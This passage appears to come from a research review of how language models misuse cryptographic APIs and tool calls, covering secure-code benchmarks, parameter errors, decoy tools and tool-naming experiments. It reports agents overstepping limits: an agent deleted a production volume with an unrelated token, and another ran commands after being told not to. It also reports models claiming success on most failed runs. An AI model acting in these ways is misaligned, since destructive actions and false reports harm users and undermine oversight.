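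A misuse pattern is a short note that describes a mistake, its consequence and how to avoid it. With these notes, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuse. However, Lu and colleagues based the notes on the kinds of misuse that Mousavi and colleagues had found, and then checked the programs for those same kinds. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a specific prohibition it is given, but not how it would handle a mistake that nobody had listed.

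The zero also excludes 64 invalid programs, whereas a search across all sources left no invalid programs to exclude. When the prompt added nothing, host name and certificate checks accounted for 60 of GPT-5.5's 61 invalid programs. If the same tasks produced most of the 64, we learn least from the zero about the checks that so often go wrong. GPT-5.5 still had its highest share of attempts that were both valid and free of detected misuse, 94.1%, with misuse patterns.

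The experiment probably understates what current models can do. The researchers switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the working that a model can write out before it answers. Each model also had only one attempt, with no chance to compile the program, read the errors and revise it.

### Agents that can run their code

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small coding model, with and without tools. The model first answered directly, then worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which gave it files and a command line. On 119 short programming tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and resisted attack rose from 60.5% to 91.6%. On whole web applications, the share rose only from 34.2% to 41.8%.

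Patir and colleagues attribute these gains to better software construction, since the agent got no feedback from the security tests. But even among the short programs that worked, the share that were secure rose from 71% to 95%, so the gains didn't come only from having fewer broken programs. The comparison doesn't show which feature of Codex caused them.

Agents did much worse on harder tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the vulnerable code was removed, and the agent had to rewrite it from a description of what it should do that didn't mention security. The agents could build, run and test their work for up to 500 turns. Their code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 25.1%. The tasks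 were difficult cases chosen from code with a known vulnerability, so these results don't estimate how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work.

More effort did not help much. For most of the models, secure solutions took about as many turns as insecure ones. In one run, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt part of a Java program that imports files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it loaded the files with the YAML library's default settings, which let an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader instead. Running the code could have revealed the unsafe setting only if Kimi-K3 had tested it with a malicious file.

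Asking the same model to try again may not help either. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on detecting insecure generated code, examined 14,495 programs that worked but were insecure. For 86% of them, all the other samples from the same model for the same task were insecure too. On a set of 80 tasks, 6% and 8% of the working programs from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure, compared with 31% and 34% for coding agents.

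These results are hard to reconcile, though differences between the tasks may explain much of the spread. All three studies mostly test weaknesses other than misuse of cryptographic APIs, such as letting an attacker insert commands or read files outside a permitted folder. So we don't yet know how far GPT-5.5's 36.6% would fall if it could reason and revise its code.

### Invented functions and other errors

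Models also call functions that do not exist, an error that is rare in programmers' finished code. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked three older models for 240 encryption programs in Rust. Only 56 compiled, and the researchers attributed 41% of the failures to invented functions.

That percentage is doubtful. One of the paper's examples of an invented function is `generate_nonce`, which creates the *nonce*, a value that the program must use only once with each key. But one of the paper's prompts told the models to call that function, and a program that called it compiled. Some models may have called it in the wrong form, which is a different mistake from inventing it.

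The paper's main security figure is that 57% of the programs that compiled had flaws, but only two programs had a critical flaw. One had a fixed key and the other used the same nonce twice. All 32 flawed programs used a shortcut that makes the program crash if encryption or decryption fails. An attacker might use this to bring down a service, but it doesn't reveal any secrets. Every prompt specified a strong cipher, so the models had fewer chances to go wrong than in the Java tests.

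Programmers also misremember names, but they usually find out when the compiler rejects the code. An invented function is one of the safer errors because the program never runs. A tool call with a made-up tool name is similar, since the application can reject it at once.

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, classified errors in ordinary library calls. They hid function names or arguments in Python and Java code from GitHub, had three code-completion models fill the gaps, and examined answers that differed from the original. They sorted the errors into four types:

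- *Intent misuse*: the function exists but does the wrong thing, such as taking absolute values where the code needs the length of a vector.
- *Hallucination*: the function or argument does not exist.
- *Missing item*: the model leaves out something required.
- *Redundancy*: the model adds something unnecessary, such as initialising a library that an earlier call has already initialised.

Hallucination was the most common type overall. It accounted for 23% to 43% of the differing answers, depending on the model, the language and what the researchers had hidden. For Python arguments, omissions were about as common. Another 17% to 43% of the differing answers were acceptable alternatives.

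The last two types come from earlier classifications of programmers' mistakes. Zhuo and colleagues added the first two because models made them so often, but no programmers did the same exercise, so the study can't show that people make them less often. Some of the hallucinations were reasonable guesses at names defined elsewhere in a project, which the models couldn't look up. A programmer would have opened the other file, and an agent could too.

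The study left out security misuse because a snippet of code isn't enough to judge it. Its types of misuse still apply fairly well to tool calls. A missing or invented argument is usually interface misuse, and intent misuse is semantic misuse.

### Do the causes match?

Ignorance seems to explain less of the misuse by models than by people. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions about published rules for secure coding, covering what each rule means, why it matters and when it applies. The four models they tested scored 94% to 97% on the rules from OWASP, a web security organisation, and 86% to 91% on rules for C and C++. Yet one of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 60.5% of the short tasks when it had no tools. Knowledge does matter, since across ten models those with higher scores tended to write more secure code. But recognising a rule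 in a question is easier than recalling it during another task.

GPT-4 sometimes showed this gap within a single answer, using the broken hash function MD5 in its code but recommending the stronger SHA-256 in the text below it. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested for the gap more directly by showing five older models their own programs, each of which contained a proven flaw. The models called 70 of the 89 programs vulnerable. This evidence is weakened by the lack of safe programs in the test, since a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux also run a company whose analysis tool found the flaws.

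The effect of reminders is better evidence that models omit rules they know. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from about 25% to 46%. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 points, and a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by only one point. The students who stored passwords safely only when asked behaved much the same way, so people also omit rules they know.

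However, most of the solutions remained insecure even with the reminder, and a model can try to follow a security rule but apply it incorrectly. In one program that Patir and colleagues examined, the model checked that a web header was valid UTF-8, a standard text encoding, but the danger came from line breaks, which are valid UTF-8 and so pass that check. Trying to make code more secure can also make it fail the task. When the researchers had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and improve its own code, it replaced CBC encryption with the stronger GCM mode, although the task needed output that a CBC program could decrypt.

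Programmers and models both make security mistakes by copying code, but a model may reproduce code from its training, whereas a programmer has to look up an example. Security experts reviewed 20 failed runs per model for Wu and colleagues and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often wrote out the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This is more likely in these tests than in a private codebase, because most of the test cases came from public projects.

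Models also follow the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that, compared with starting from nothing, agents wrote less secure server code when the nearby code was insecure and more secure code when it was secure. In C and C++ projects, every agent did worse when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. A team can change the examples a model sees while it works more easily than it can change what the model learned in training.

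Experiments on small models also suggest that models have the relevant knowledge but don't always use it. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) fed five models 48,000 pairs of programs that differed in one cryptographic choice, such as SHA-256 or SHA-1. They recorded the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and looked for a consistent difference between the secure and insecure versions. Adding that difference to the activations while a model wrote new code raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share. The gains remained when the researchers calculated the difference without examples of the kind of misuse they were testing, so the models seem to represent something more general than a list of bad algorithms. The models were far smaller than current leading ones,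 and four of them produced slightly more programs with structural errors when the difference was added.

Programmers' overconfidence has only a rough counterpart in models. A model is more uncertain when it spreads its probability more widely over possible next words, and an application could in principle use that spread as a warning. *SPLASH* found that this measure barely separated insecure programs from secure ones, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an agent's edits, it scored 0.40.

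## What errors do agents make when they call tools?

Benchmarks of tool use usually report how many tasks an agent completed, but a designer can't tell from that number what went wrong in the rest. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave agents 158 MCP tools for desktop programs such as LibreOffice Writer and VS Code, and the best "tool invocation rate" was 36.3%. A task counted toward that rate only if the agent finished it and was also right to use a tool or to do without one, so an agent that chose the right tool and then failed for another reason got no credit.

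Other studies from 2025 and 2026 do separate the causes. Together they suggest that recent models rarely violate a parameter schema but often send valid calls that are wrong for the task.

### Calls that break the schema

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary audit of failed tool calls by seven frontier models. Only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The rest followed it but contained wrong values.

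Recent models can still get the format of a tool call wrong in an unfamiliar setting. On tasks adapted from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% because software could not parse most of its output. With three examples in the prompt, it scored 61.6%. The prompt apparently asked for a bare JSON object instead of the format OpenAI trains its models to use for tool calls, so we can probably learn little about ordinary use from this failure.

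Invented parameter names were uncommon even in older models. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2, and found invented names in at most 3.7% of runs under any condition. The highest rate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.2%. Invented names were much more common when Zhuo and colleagues had models fill gaps in code. One likely reason is that a tool definition gives the model the correct names, whereas in code it often has to remember or guess them.

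Very small models still break schemas, and the one experiment that isolates the effect of having a schema used such a model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Sigdel and Baral gave it the same information about its tools as prose, as a schema, or as a schema with detailed error messages whenever a call broke the schema. The model had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The table shows the average number of errors per run.

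| | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The schema cut interface misuse by about a third, but semantic misuse more than tripled. Step limits averaged seven, and errors totaled 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema, so almost every step went wrong either way. More calls were valid with the schema, but at least nine in ten valid calls failed or were wrong for the task in both conditions. The rise in semantic misuse therefore doesn't mean that the schema led the model to choose worse.

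The experiment is weak evidence about better models. The model solved none of its eight tasks in any condition, so we can't tell whether fewer malformed calls would have led to more completed tasks. The detailed error messages made no difference, but a model this limited may have been unable to use them.

### Valid calls with wrong values

To study wrong values separately, Yu and colleagues built ParamBench, which tells the model which tool to call and asks only for the parameters. Its 1,022 cases come from the records of an agent system that diagnoses faults in cloud networks, and from the schemas of 81 cloud-network APIs. A fixed rule sorts them into five levels of difficulty:

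- *Level 1*: the parameters are a flat list, and the request supplies everything the model needs.
- *Level 2*: there is at most one layer of nesting (a parameter inside another parameter), and at most one value comes from an earlier call's result, where it is easy to find.
- *Level 3*: there are up to two layers of nesting, and more values may come from earlier results, or from deeper inside them.
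- *Level 4*: there are up to three layers, and whether some field is required or valid depends on the value of another.
- *Level 5*: anything more complicated.

In one level 5 case, a user reports slow database queries and asks for performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to copy the database's identifier from an earlier result, choose three metric names that match the request, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day. Without the conversion, the call would still be valid but would return normal curves for the wrong six hours.

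The four models tested were GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. With three examples in the prompt, they got 34.5% to 41.3% of the ParamBench calls exactly right. They did about as badly on NESTFUL, where calls depend on the results of earlier ones, with 31% to 42%. On the easiest of the other benchmarks, they got 83% to 85%.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. One wrong field makes a whole call wrong, and with credit for individual fields, the models scored much higher on ParamBench, at 66% to 81%. The reference answers may also be too narrow. After training on a few hundred examples from each benchmark, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, beat all four on the Berkeley tasks by 12.6 points and on another benchmark by 7.9. It probably did so by learning the conventions of the reference answers, such as which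 optional fields to fill in, rather than by understanding the requests better. Some of the larger models' "errors" may therefore have been acceptable calls.

The paper breaks results down by level only for Qwen3-8B. After training on labelled examples, the model got 85% of level 1 calls and no level 5 calls right, although the test contained only 20 level 1 calls.

A model's internal activity can help predict whether a value will be wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations just before it wrote each value. The classifier scored 0.986 at separating right values from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to its own words scored 0.914, far better than a similar measure scored at spotting insecure code in *SPLASH*. In principle, an application could hold back doubtful calls. But the classifier needs access to the model's activations,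 and on NESTFUL such classifiers scored only 0.71 to 0.77.

### Where wrong values come from

An agent can take a value from the user's request, the tool's documentation or an earlier tool's result. To find out which of these leads to which errors, Xiong and colleagues first sorted the mistakes of one agent into five categories:

- *Missing information*: the agent leaves out a parameter the task needs.
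- *Redundant information*: it sets an extra parameter that the user did not mention, such as a limit on the number of results.
- *Hallucinated name*: it uses a parameter that the tool does not have.
- *Task deviation*: the value is acceptable to the tool but wrong for the task, such as "US" when the user asked about Australia.
- *Specification mismatch*: the value breaks the documented type, range or format, such as "Australia" where the tool needs "AU".

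Task deviation and redundant information are semantic misuse. Hallucinated names and missing required parameters are interface misuse. A specification mismatch is also interface misuse if the schema contains the rule it breaks. Otherwise, it is usually an execution failure.

The researchers then repeated 600 runs for each of the four models with 15 kinds of change to the inputs. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini under six of these changes. The last two columns show how many calls ran without an error and how many tasks the agent completed.

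| Change | Task deviation | Specification mismatch | Missing information | Calls that ran | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field names in results restyled | 20.2% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 99.3% | 84.8% |
| Parameter descriptions removed | 15.8% | 2.2% | 15.3% | 99.1% | 86.5% |
| Parameter descriptions replaced with wrong ones | 26.0% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 98.8% | 85.5% |
| Parameter types changed to wrong ones | 49.0% | 24.0% | 8.5% | 87.9% | 67.8% |
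| First detail removed from the request | 51.3% | 3.0% | 9.3% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| Format of results corrupted | 13.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 99.1% | 56.3% |

The first row is a rough baseline because restyling a field name, such as changing `user_id` to `userId`, should hardly matter. Even so, a fifth of those runs deviated from the expected values. The main results include no repeat runs with nothing changed, so much of that fifth may be ordinary variation between runs. Only rates well above a fifth are good evidence that a change caused harm.

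Wrong types in the documentation raised specification mismatches to between 20% and 24% for all four models, while no other change raised them above 7.3%. A model that followed the altered documentation would have made exactly this mistake, so the result partly shows that models rely on the documented types. Removing the descriptions mainly led models to leave out parameters.

When the user's request lacked a detail, the models usually made it up. They couldn't ask for it, as a good agent might, because the experiment allowed no further conversation. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's calls still ran, but it failed a third of the tasks. Corrupted results reduced task completion the most, again with almost no failed calls.

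None of the changes had much effect on hallucinated names, so Xiong and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' training. Newer models may respond differently to these changes, since even the best of the four is now far behind today's leading models.

### Choosing the wrong tool

ParamBench does not test how agents choose tools. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tests this with *canary tools*, which are altered copies of real tools that look plausible but are wrong for the task. The researchers made six kinds and mixed them with 12 real tools for searching, arithmetic, weather, files and databases. Eight models attempted each of 120 tasks three times, with the canary tools most relevant to that task.

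For each kind of decoy, the table shows the share of tasks in which a model called the decoy when it was present. The hosted models are Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

| Decoy | Clue in its definition | Six hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims exaggerated powers | Boastful wording, such as "research-grade" | 21.6% | 19.7% |
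| Needs a login the agent lacks | Mentions private resources, but not the login | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Covers only one special case, such as one city | The name, and the lack of parameters | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Returns old, stored data | The description mentions it | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Is an outdated version | An old date or version number | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Requires a key the agent lacks | The schema lists the key as required | 0.8% | 24.5% |

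The hosted models rarely called a decoy whose definition plainly showed the problem, but had more trouble with the two kinds whose definitions were misleading or incomplete. For instance, when a user asked for 5 miles in kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of `convert_units`. The researchers treat this as a failure to check whether the task needs such a powerful tool. But nothing in the definition shows that the advanced tool would give a worse answer, and a person might well have chosen it too. The results therefore suggest that bad descriptions caused these models' errors at least as much as careless reading did.

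The share of calls that went to decoys varied widely between models, averaging 1.0% per task for Opus 4.8, 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama. The cheaper Gemini model did slightly better than the more expensive one, so a designer can't assume that a higher-priced model will choose more carefully. When the wording was less boastful, GPT-4.1 called the exaggerated tools in 49.2% of tasks, down from 57.9%, which suggests that the boasting was only part of the reason it called them.

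Agents could often recover from choosing a decoy. They completed 52% of these tasks when they went on to call a correct tool and 16% when they didn't. Opus 4.8 recovered in 9 of the 11 tasks where it called a decoy, but Llama recovered in only 18% of 162 such tasks.

### Calls that fail without a clear result

Execution failures are more dangerous when the agent can't tell from the error whether the action took place. If an agent sends a payment, receives a server error and retries without checking, the recipient may get the money twice.

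*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated world of nine apps. One of the agent's actions returned the same server error whether or not the action had gone through. A careful agent would check before trying again. On average, the models mishandled 49.7% of these runs, mostly by repeating the action without checking. In 41% of the mishandled runs the action took effect twice, and in 51% the app refused the repeat, so the app's design prevented about half of the possible harm. The researchers regard the 49.7% as an upper bound because they could not always observe what had happened.

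Some of the strongest models did almost as well with the ambiguous error as without it. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks in the ordinary version and 96.2% with the ambiguous error, and GPT-6 Astra also did about equally well in both. But GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5% to 79.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash from 92.4% to 76.7%, and the weaker DeepSeek V3.2 from 58.6% to 38.3%. A completed task doesn't prove that the agent checked before repeating a call, since repeating it without checking can be harmless.

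Other evidence suggests that strong models do repeat actions. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

Users often can't rely on the agent's own report to find such errors. Even without any planted problems, the 16 models claimed success in an average of 81% of their failed runs. Fable 5.1 failed only 3.4% of its runs, but claimed success in 62% of those.

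### Damage to live systems

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch in the staging environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

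Several properties of the interface contributed:

- The deletion request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. It did not name an environment, so nothing in the call itself distinguished staging from production.
- The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that the process of creating a token didn't make it clear which kind to choose.
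- The API asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume at once.
- The same call also removed the volume's backups, as far as the customer could see.

Crane's company had to restore a three-month-old copy and rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while car rental customers were arriving at the counters. Railway, which kept separate off-site backups, later recovered the missing data.

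Nobody can establish why the agent made the deletion. Crane presents its written "confession" as proof that it knowingly broke its rules, but an account written afterwards is weak evidence. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, but the agent sent its request to a web API. We can't tell whether a rule that mentioned volumes would have stopped the agent, but a token limited to web domains would have, whatever the agent's reasons.

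In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a second Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports that the company's built-in agent, asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. Abdelwahab writes that this agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. The customer, whose account is unverified, doesn't say whether they saw and approved such a step, whether the safeguard existed at the time, or whether it failed.

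Antipov retells a case in which an agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of a scratch copy's. As in the PocketOS deletion, a single identifier or address determined what the software would destroy, and the wrong value looked just as valid as the right one.

Sometimes the fault lies in the application that runs the agent. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user of Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team blamed a bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. A better tool definition would probably not have prevented this.

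### How often do agents act irreversibly?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available figures from real use. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

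An irreversible call may be correct, since somebody presumably wanted to send most customer emails. The 0.8% rate therefore measures how often an error would be hard to undo, not how often agents make one. It is also a rate per call, and an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at random, about a third of 50-call tasks would contain at least one, but they must be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where people can undo many changes, so the rate could rise as agents take on more work in sales or finance.

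The classification is also limited because Anthropic could see only its own models' traffic and had to judge each call in isolation. It often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a customer's own system checked the call afterwards.

Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But users can't interrupt in time to prevent a deletion that takes effect immediately.

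Researchers can identify mistakes in simulations because they know what the task required. In Lia and Roy Dipta's tests without planted problems, 1.5% of runs had an irreversible effect outside the task. Kovalenko and Redchych cite another benchmark, ClawsBench, in which agents working with simulated email, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. These rates depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as unsafe, so neither is an estimate for real use.

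Incident reports don't show how often agents make these errors. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the PocketOS deletion as one incident with three reports, but nobody knows how many agents could have deleted a database in April 2026 and did not, so a rate can't be calculated. A smaller problem is that reports can get details wrong. One of the three, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday and Crane's account places the deletion the day before.

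The number of incidents is uncertain. People are much more likely to publicise the loss of a company database than a change to the wrong file that they reversed in a minute, and a company may prefer to keep a serious loss quiet. Semantic misuse can also go unnoticed, particularly when the agent reports success. Calculating a rate would require records of whole agent sessions, including uneventful ones, and a way to tell mistaken calls from intended ones. Anthropic cannot reliably link its API customers' separate requests into sessions.

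## How do names and parameter structure affect what an agent calls?

An agent sees a tool's name and parameters each time it chooses a call, and a designer can usually change them without touching the code behind the tool. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested the effects of such changes in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, starting with the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools. Among these, 169 tools for sending email were named `send_email`, but they used 78 different sets of parameters. An agent connected to several servers may therefore have to choose between tools that do the same job and differ only in such details.

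### Changing one field at a time

In each trial, Li and colleagues gave a model a request and two, three or five tools that could all carry it out. Apart from a random two-letter suffix that distinguished the servers, the tools differed in only one field (the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter schema). The researchers rotated the order so that each tool appeared equally often in each position, and they recorded which tool the model called but did not run it.

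The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each of the five tasks had 50 requests. The table shows how the parameters varied.

| Task | More common form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |
| Get the weather | `location` | `input` |
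| Report an issue on GitHub | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` | one dictionary, `params_dict` |
| Place an order | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` | one object containing the same three fields |
| Propose a code change on GitHub | `owner` and `repo` separately | one `repository` string |

Every tool in these trials could do the job, so no choice was wrong. The main results therefore measure which tools agents prefer, not how often a bad name causes misuse.

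An agent's preferences can still affect safety when tools for the same task carry different risks. Suppose one server's delete tool moves files to a recycle bin and another's erases them. If the second has neater parameters, an agent may choose it for a reason unrelated to the user's interests.

### Separating preference from position

Models also tend to pick whichever tool comes first in the list. To separate this habit from the effect of an edit, Li and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice:

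```
P(i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

P(i) is the probability that the model calls the tool in position i. The value x_i is 1 if that tool has the more common form of the field (or the fuller description) and 0 if it doesn't. β measures the effect of the edit, and γ_i measures the effect of position i relative to the last position, whose γ is 0. The denominator sums over all the available tools so that the probabilities add up to 1.

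A model choosing between two email tools might have a preference of β = 3 for the parameter name `to` and γ = 1 for the tool that comes first (both values are invented). If the tool with `to` is second, its weight is exp(3), about 20.1, and the other tool's is exp(1), about 2.7, so the model calls the tool with `to` 20.1 / 22.8 = 88% of the time. If the tool with `to` is first, its weight is exp(4), about 54.6, the other tool's is 1, and its share rises to 98%. With a weaker preference of β = 0.5, the tool with `to` would get only 38% of the calls in second place, and the model would usually call whichever tool came first.

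### Which fields mattered

The table summarises the trials with three tools. Li and colleagues estimated β for each model and task, counting two wordings of the GitHub code request as separate tasks. They could not compute every estimate because some models made the same choice in every trial. An estimate counts as clear here if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Field changed | Clear effects | Direction of the clear effects |
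|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 favour the more common form |
| Description | 21 of 30 | all favour the fuller one |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 favour the more common form |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | all favour the more common form |

The clear effects of the schema were also large, with a median of 3.82, which multiplies the odds of a call by about 46. The median for server names was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4. When two email tools differed in all four fields at once, the schema still had the largest effect for four of the five models, while the description had the largest effect for Qwen.

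The experiment's tool names were all clear, such as `create_issue` and `create_github_issue`, so a model had little reason to prefer one over another. None was as vague as `manage_volume` or `run`, so the results don't show that a tool's name hardly matters. Some of the parameter names were much worse, such as `input` for a city.

When only the names differed, a tool's position in the list often determined whether the model called it. With two tools for placing an order, all five models called the first one in 92% to 100% of these trials. Qwen called the first tool even when the parameters differed, while GPT-5.4 mini called the tool with separate parameters 97% of the time, regardless of its position. A developer who tests a new name in only one position could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of the name.

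In the email task, when few competing tools had descriptions that explained their parameters, three of the models were more likely to call a tool that did. When most competing tools had such descriptions, the advantage disappeared, and Gemini more often chose the tool with the short description.

### What a parameter's name implies

To find out why the email parameters had such an effect, Li and colleagues renamed them one at a time. The table shows the renamed tool's lowest and highest share of calls across the five models when the alternative was a tool with the usual names. A share of 50% means no preference.

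| Change | Calls to the renamed tool |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1–10% |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35–51% |
| `body` becomes `text` | 46–55% |
| `to` becomes `recipient_id`, and both tools describe the field identically | 40–50% |

The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words. More likely, they avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an internal identifier, such as a customer number, and the request supplied an email address. This was reasonable given the information they had, and most of the avoidance disappeared once they had a description of what the field was for.

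One variation did produce errors. In it, the agent also had to copy in a second person, and only one of the two tools had a `cc` field. When that tool also had the usual `to` field, all five models chose it every time, even when it was listed second. When it had `recipient_id` instead, Gemini and Qwen still always chose it, but GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called the tool without `cc`.

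This is semantic misuse caused by a single parameter name. Unless the model put both addresses in `to`, the email would go out without the copy and the tool would still report success. Neither tool in this test described its fields, but the earlier result suggests that a short description such as "the recipient's email address" would help.

The result partly supports the first of the five claims drawn from research on programmers, that callers go wrong when a name suggests the wrong meaning. But the programmers who set the cURL option to `true` gave a misleading parameter a wrong value, whereas these models mostly avoided theirs because they could use another tool. An agent with only one email tool would have to fill in `recipient_id`, and it might waste a step looking for an identifier that doesn't exist.

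### Separate and grouped parameters

Models generally chose a tool that listed its parameters separately over one that packed them into a single container. In the GitHub issue task, they chose the separate version in at least 93% of trials. However, the two versions differed in more than grouping. The container, `params_dict`, accepted anything and didn't list its required fields, so the model would have had to guess them.

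The order task is a better test, because the grouped version declared the same three fields with the same types. With three tools, four of the five models still leaned towards separate parameters, while DeepSeek had no clear preference. With two tools, Claude chose the separate version 76% of the time and Gemini 44%. Grouping alone therefore seems to lower a tool's share less consistently than hiding fields does. Describing the nested fields raised the grouped tool's share for some models and lowered it for others.

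The best structure also depends on how users phrase their requests. In the code-change task, half the requests gave the owner and the repository separately, and the other half gave them as one path, such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard". Requests with a path weakened every model's preference for separate parameters. Claude's β fell from 5.47 to 2.78, and Qwen's preference reversed, with β falling from 6.05 to −1.01. A designer who knows that users will paste in paths may do better with a parameter that takes a path.

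None of this shows that separate parameters lead to fewer wrong values. A model might prefer them because they are easier to fill in correctly, or because they are more common in its training data. ParamBench can't settle this because its harder calls had more nesting and drew more values from earlier results. A direct test would give an agent only the grouped or only the separate version and check the values it wrote.

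### What happens when names disappear

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions can make up for uninformative names. It replaced the names of tools and parameters with labels such as `FUNC_0` and `ARG_1` but kept the descriptions. The agents ran on models from 2024 and had to answer questions about 11 databases.

In one version of the benchmark, each question had its own tool, and the agent had to find it among about 125 on average. Hiding the tools' names cut performance by only 3%. Hiding a name has little effect when the description repeats it, as with one tool whose long name began `get_free_meal_count_ratio` and whose description was "Get free meal count ratio for a given county".

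In two other versions, the agents combined more general tools, such as one that filters a table and another that sorts it. When these tools had no names, the agents completed almost no tasks. Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the general tools' descriptions, which were harder to interpret.

That may well be right, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The general tools required nearly three calls per question instead of one, so an agent had more chances to go wrong. Agents using them also completed only 5% to 17% of tasks even when the names were visible, compared with 32% to 50% with the specific tools, so "collapse" overstates a fall from 10% to nearly zero.

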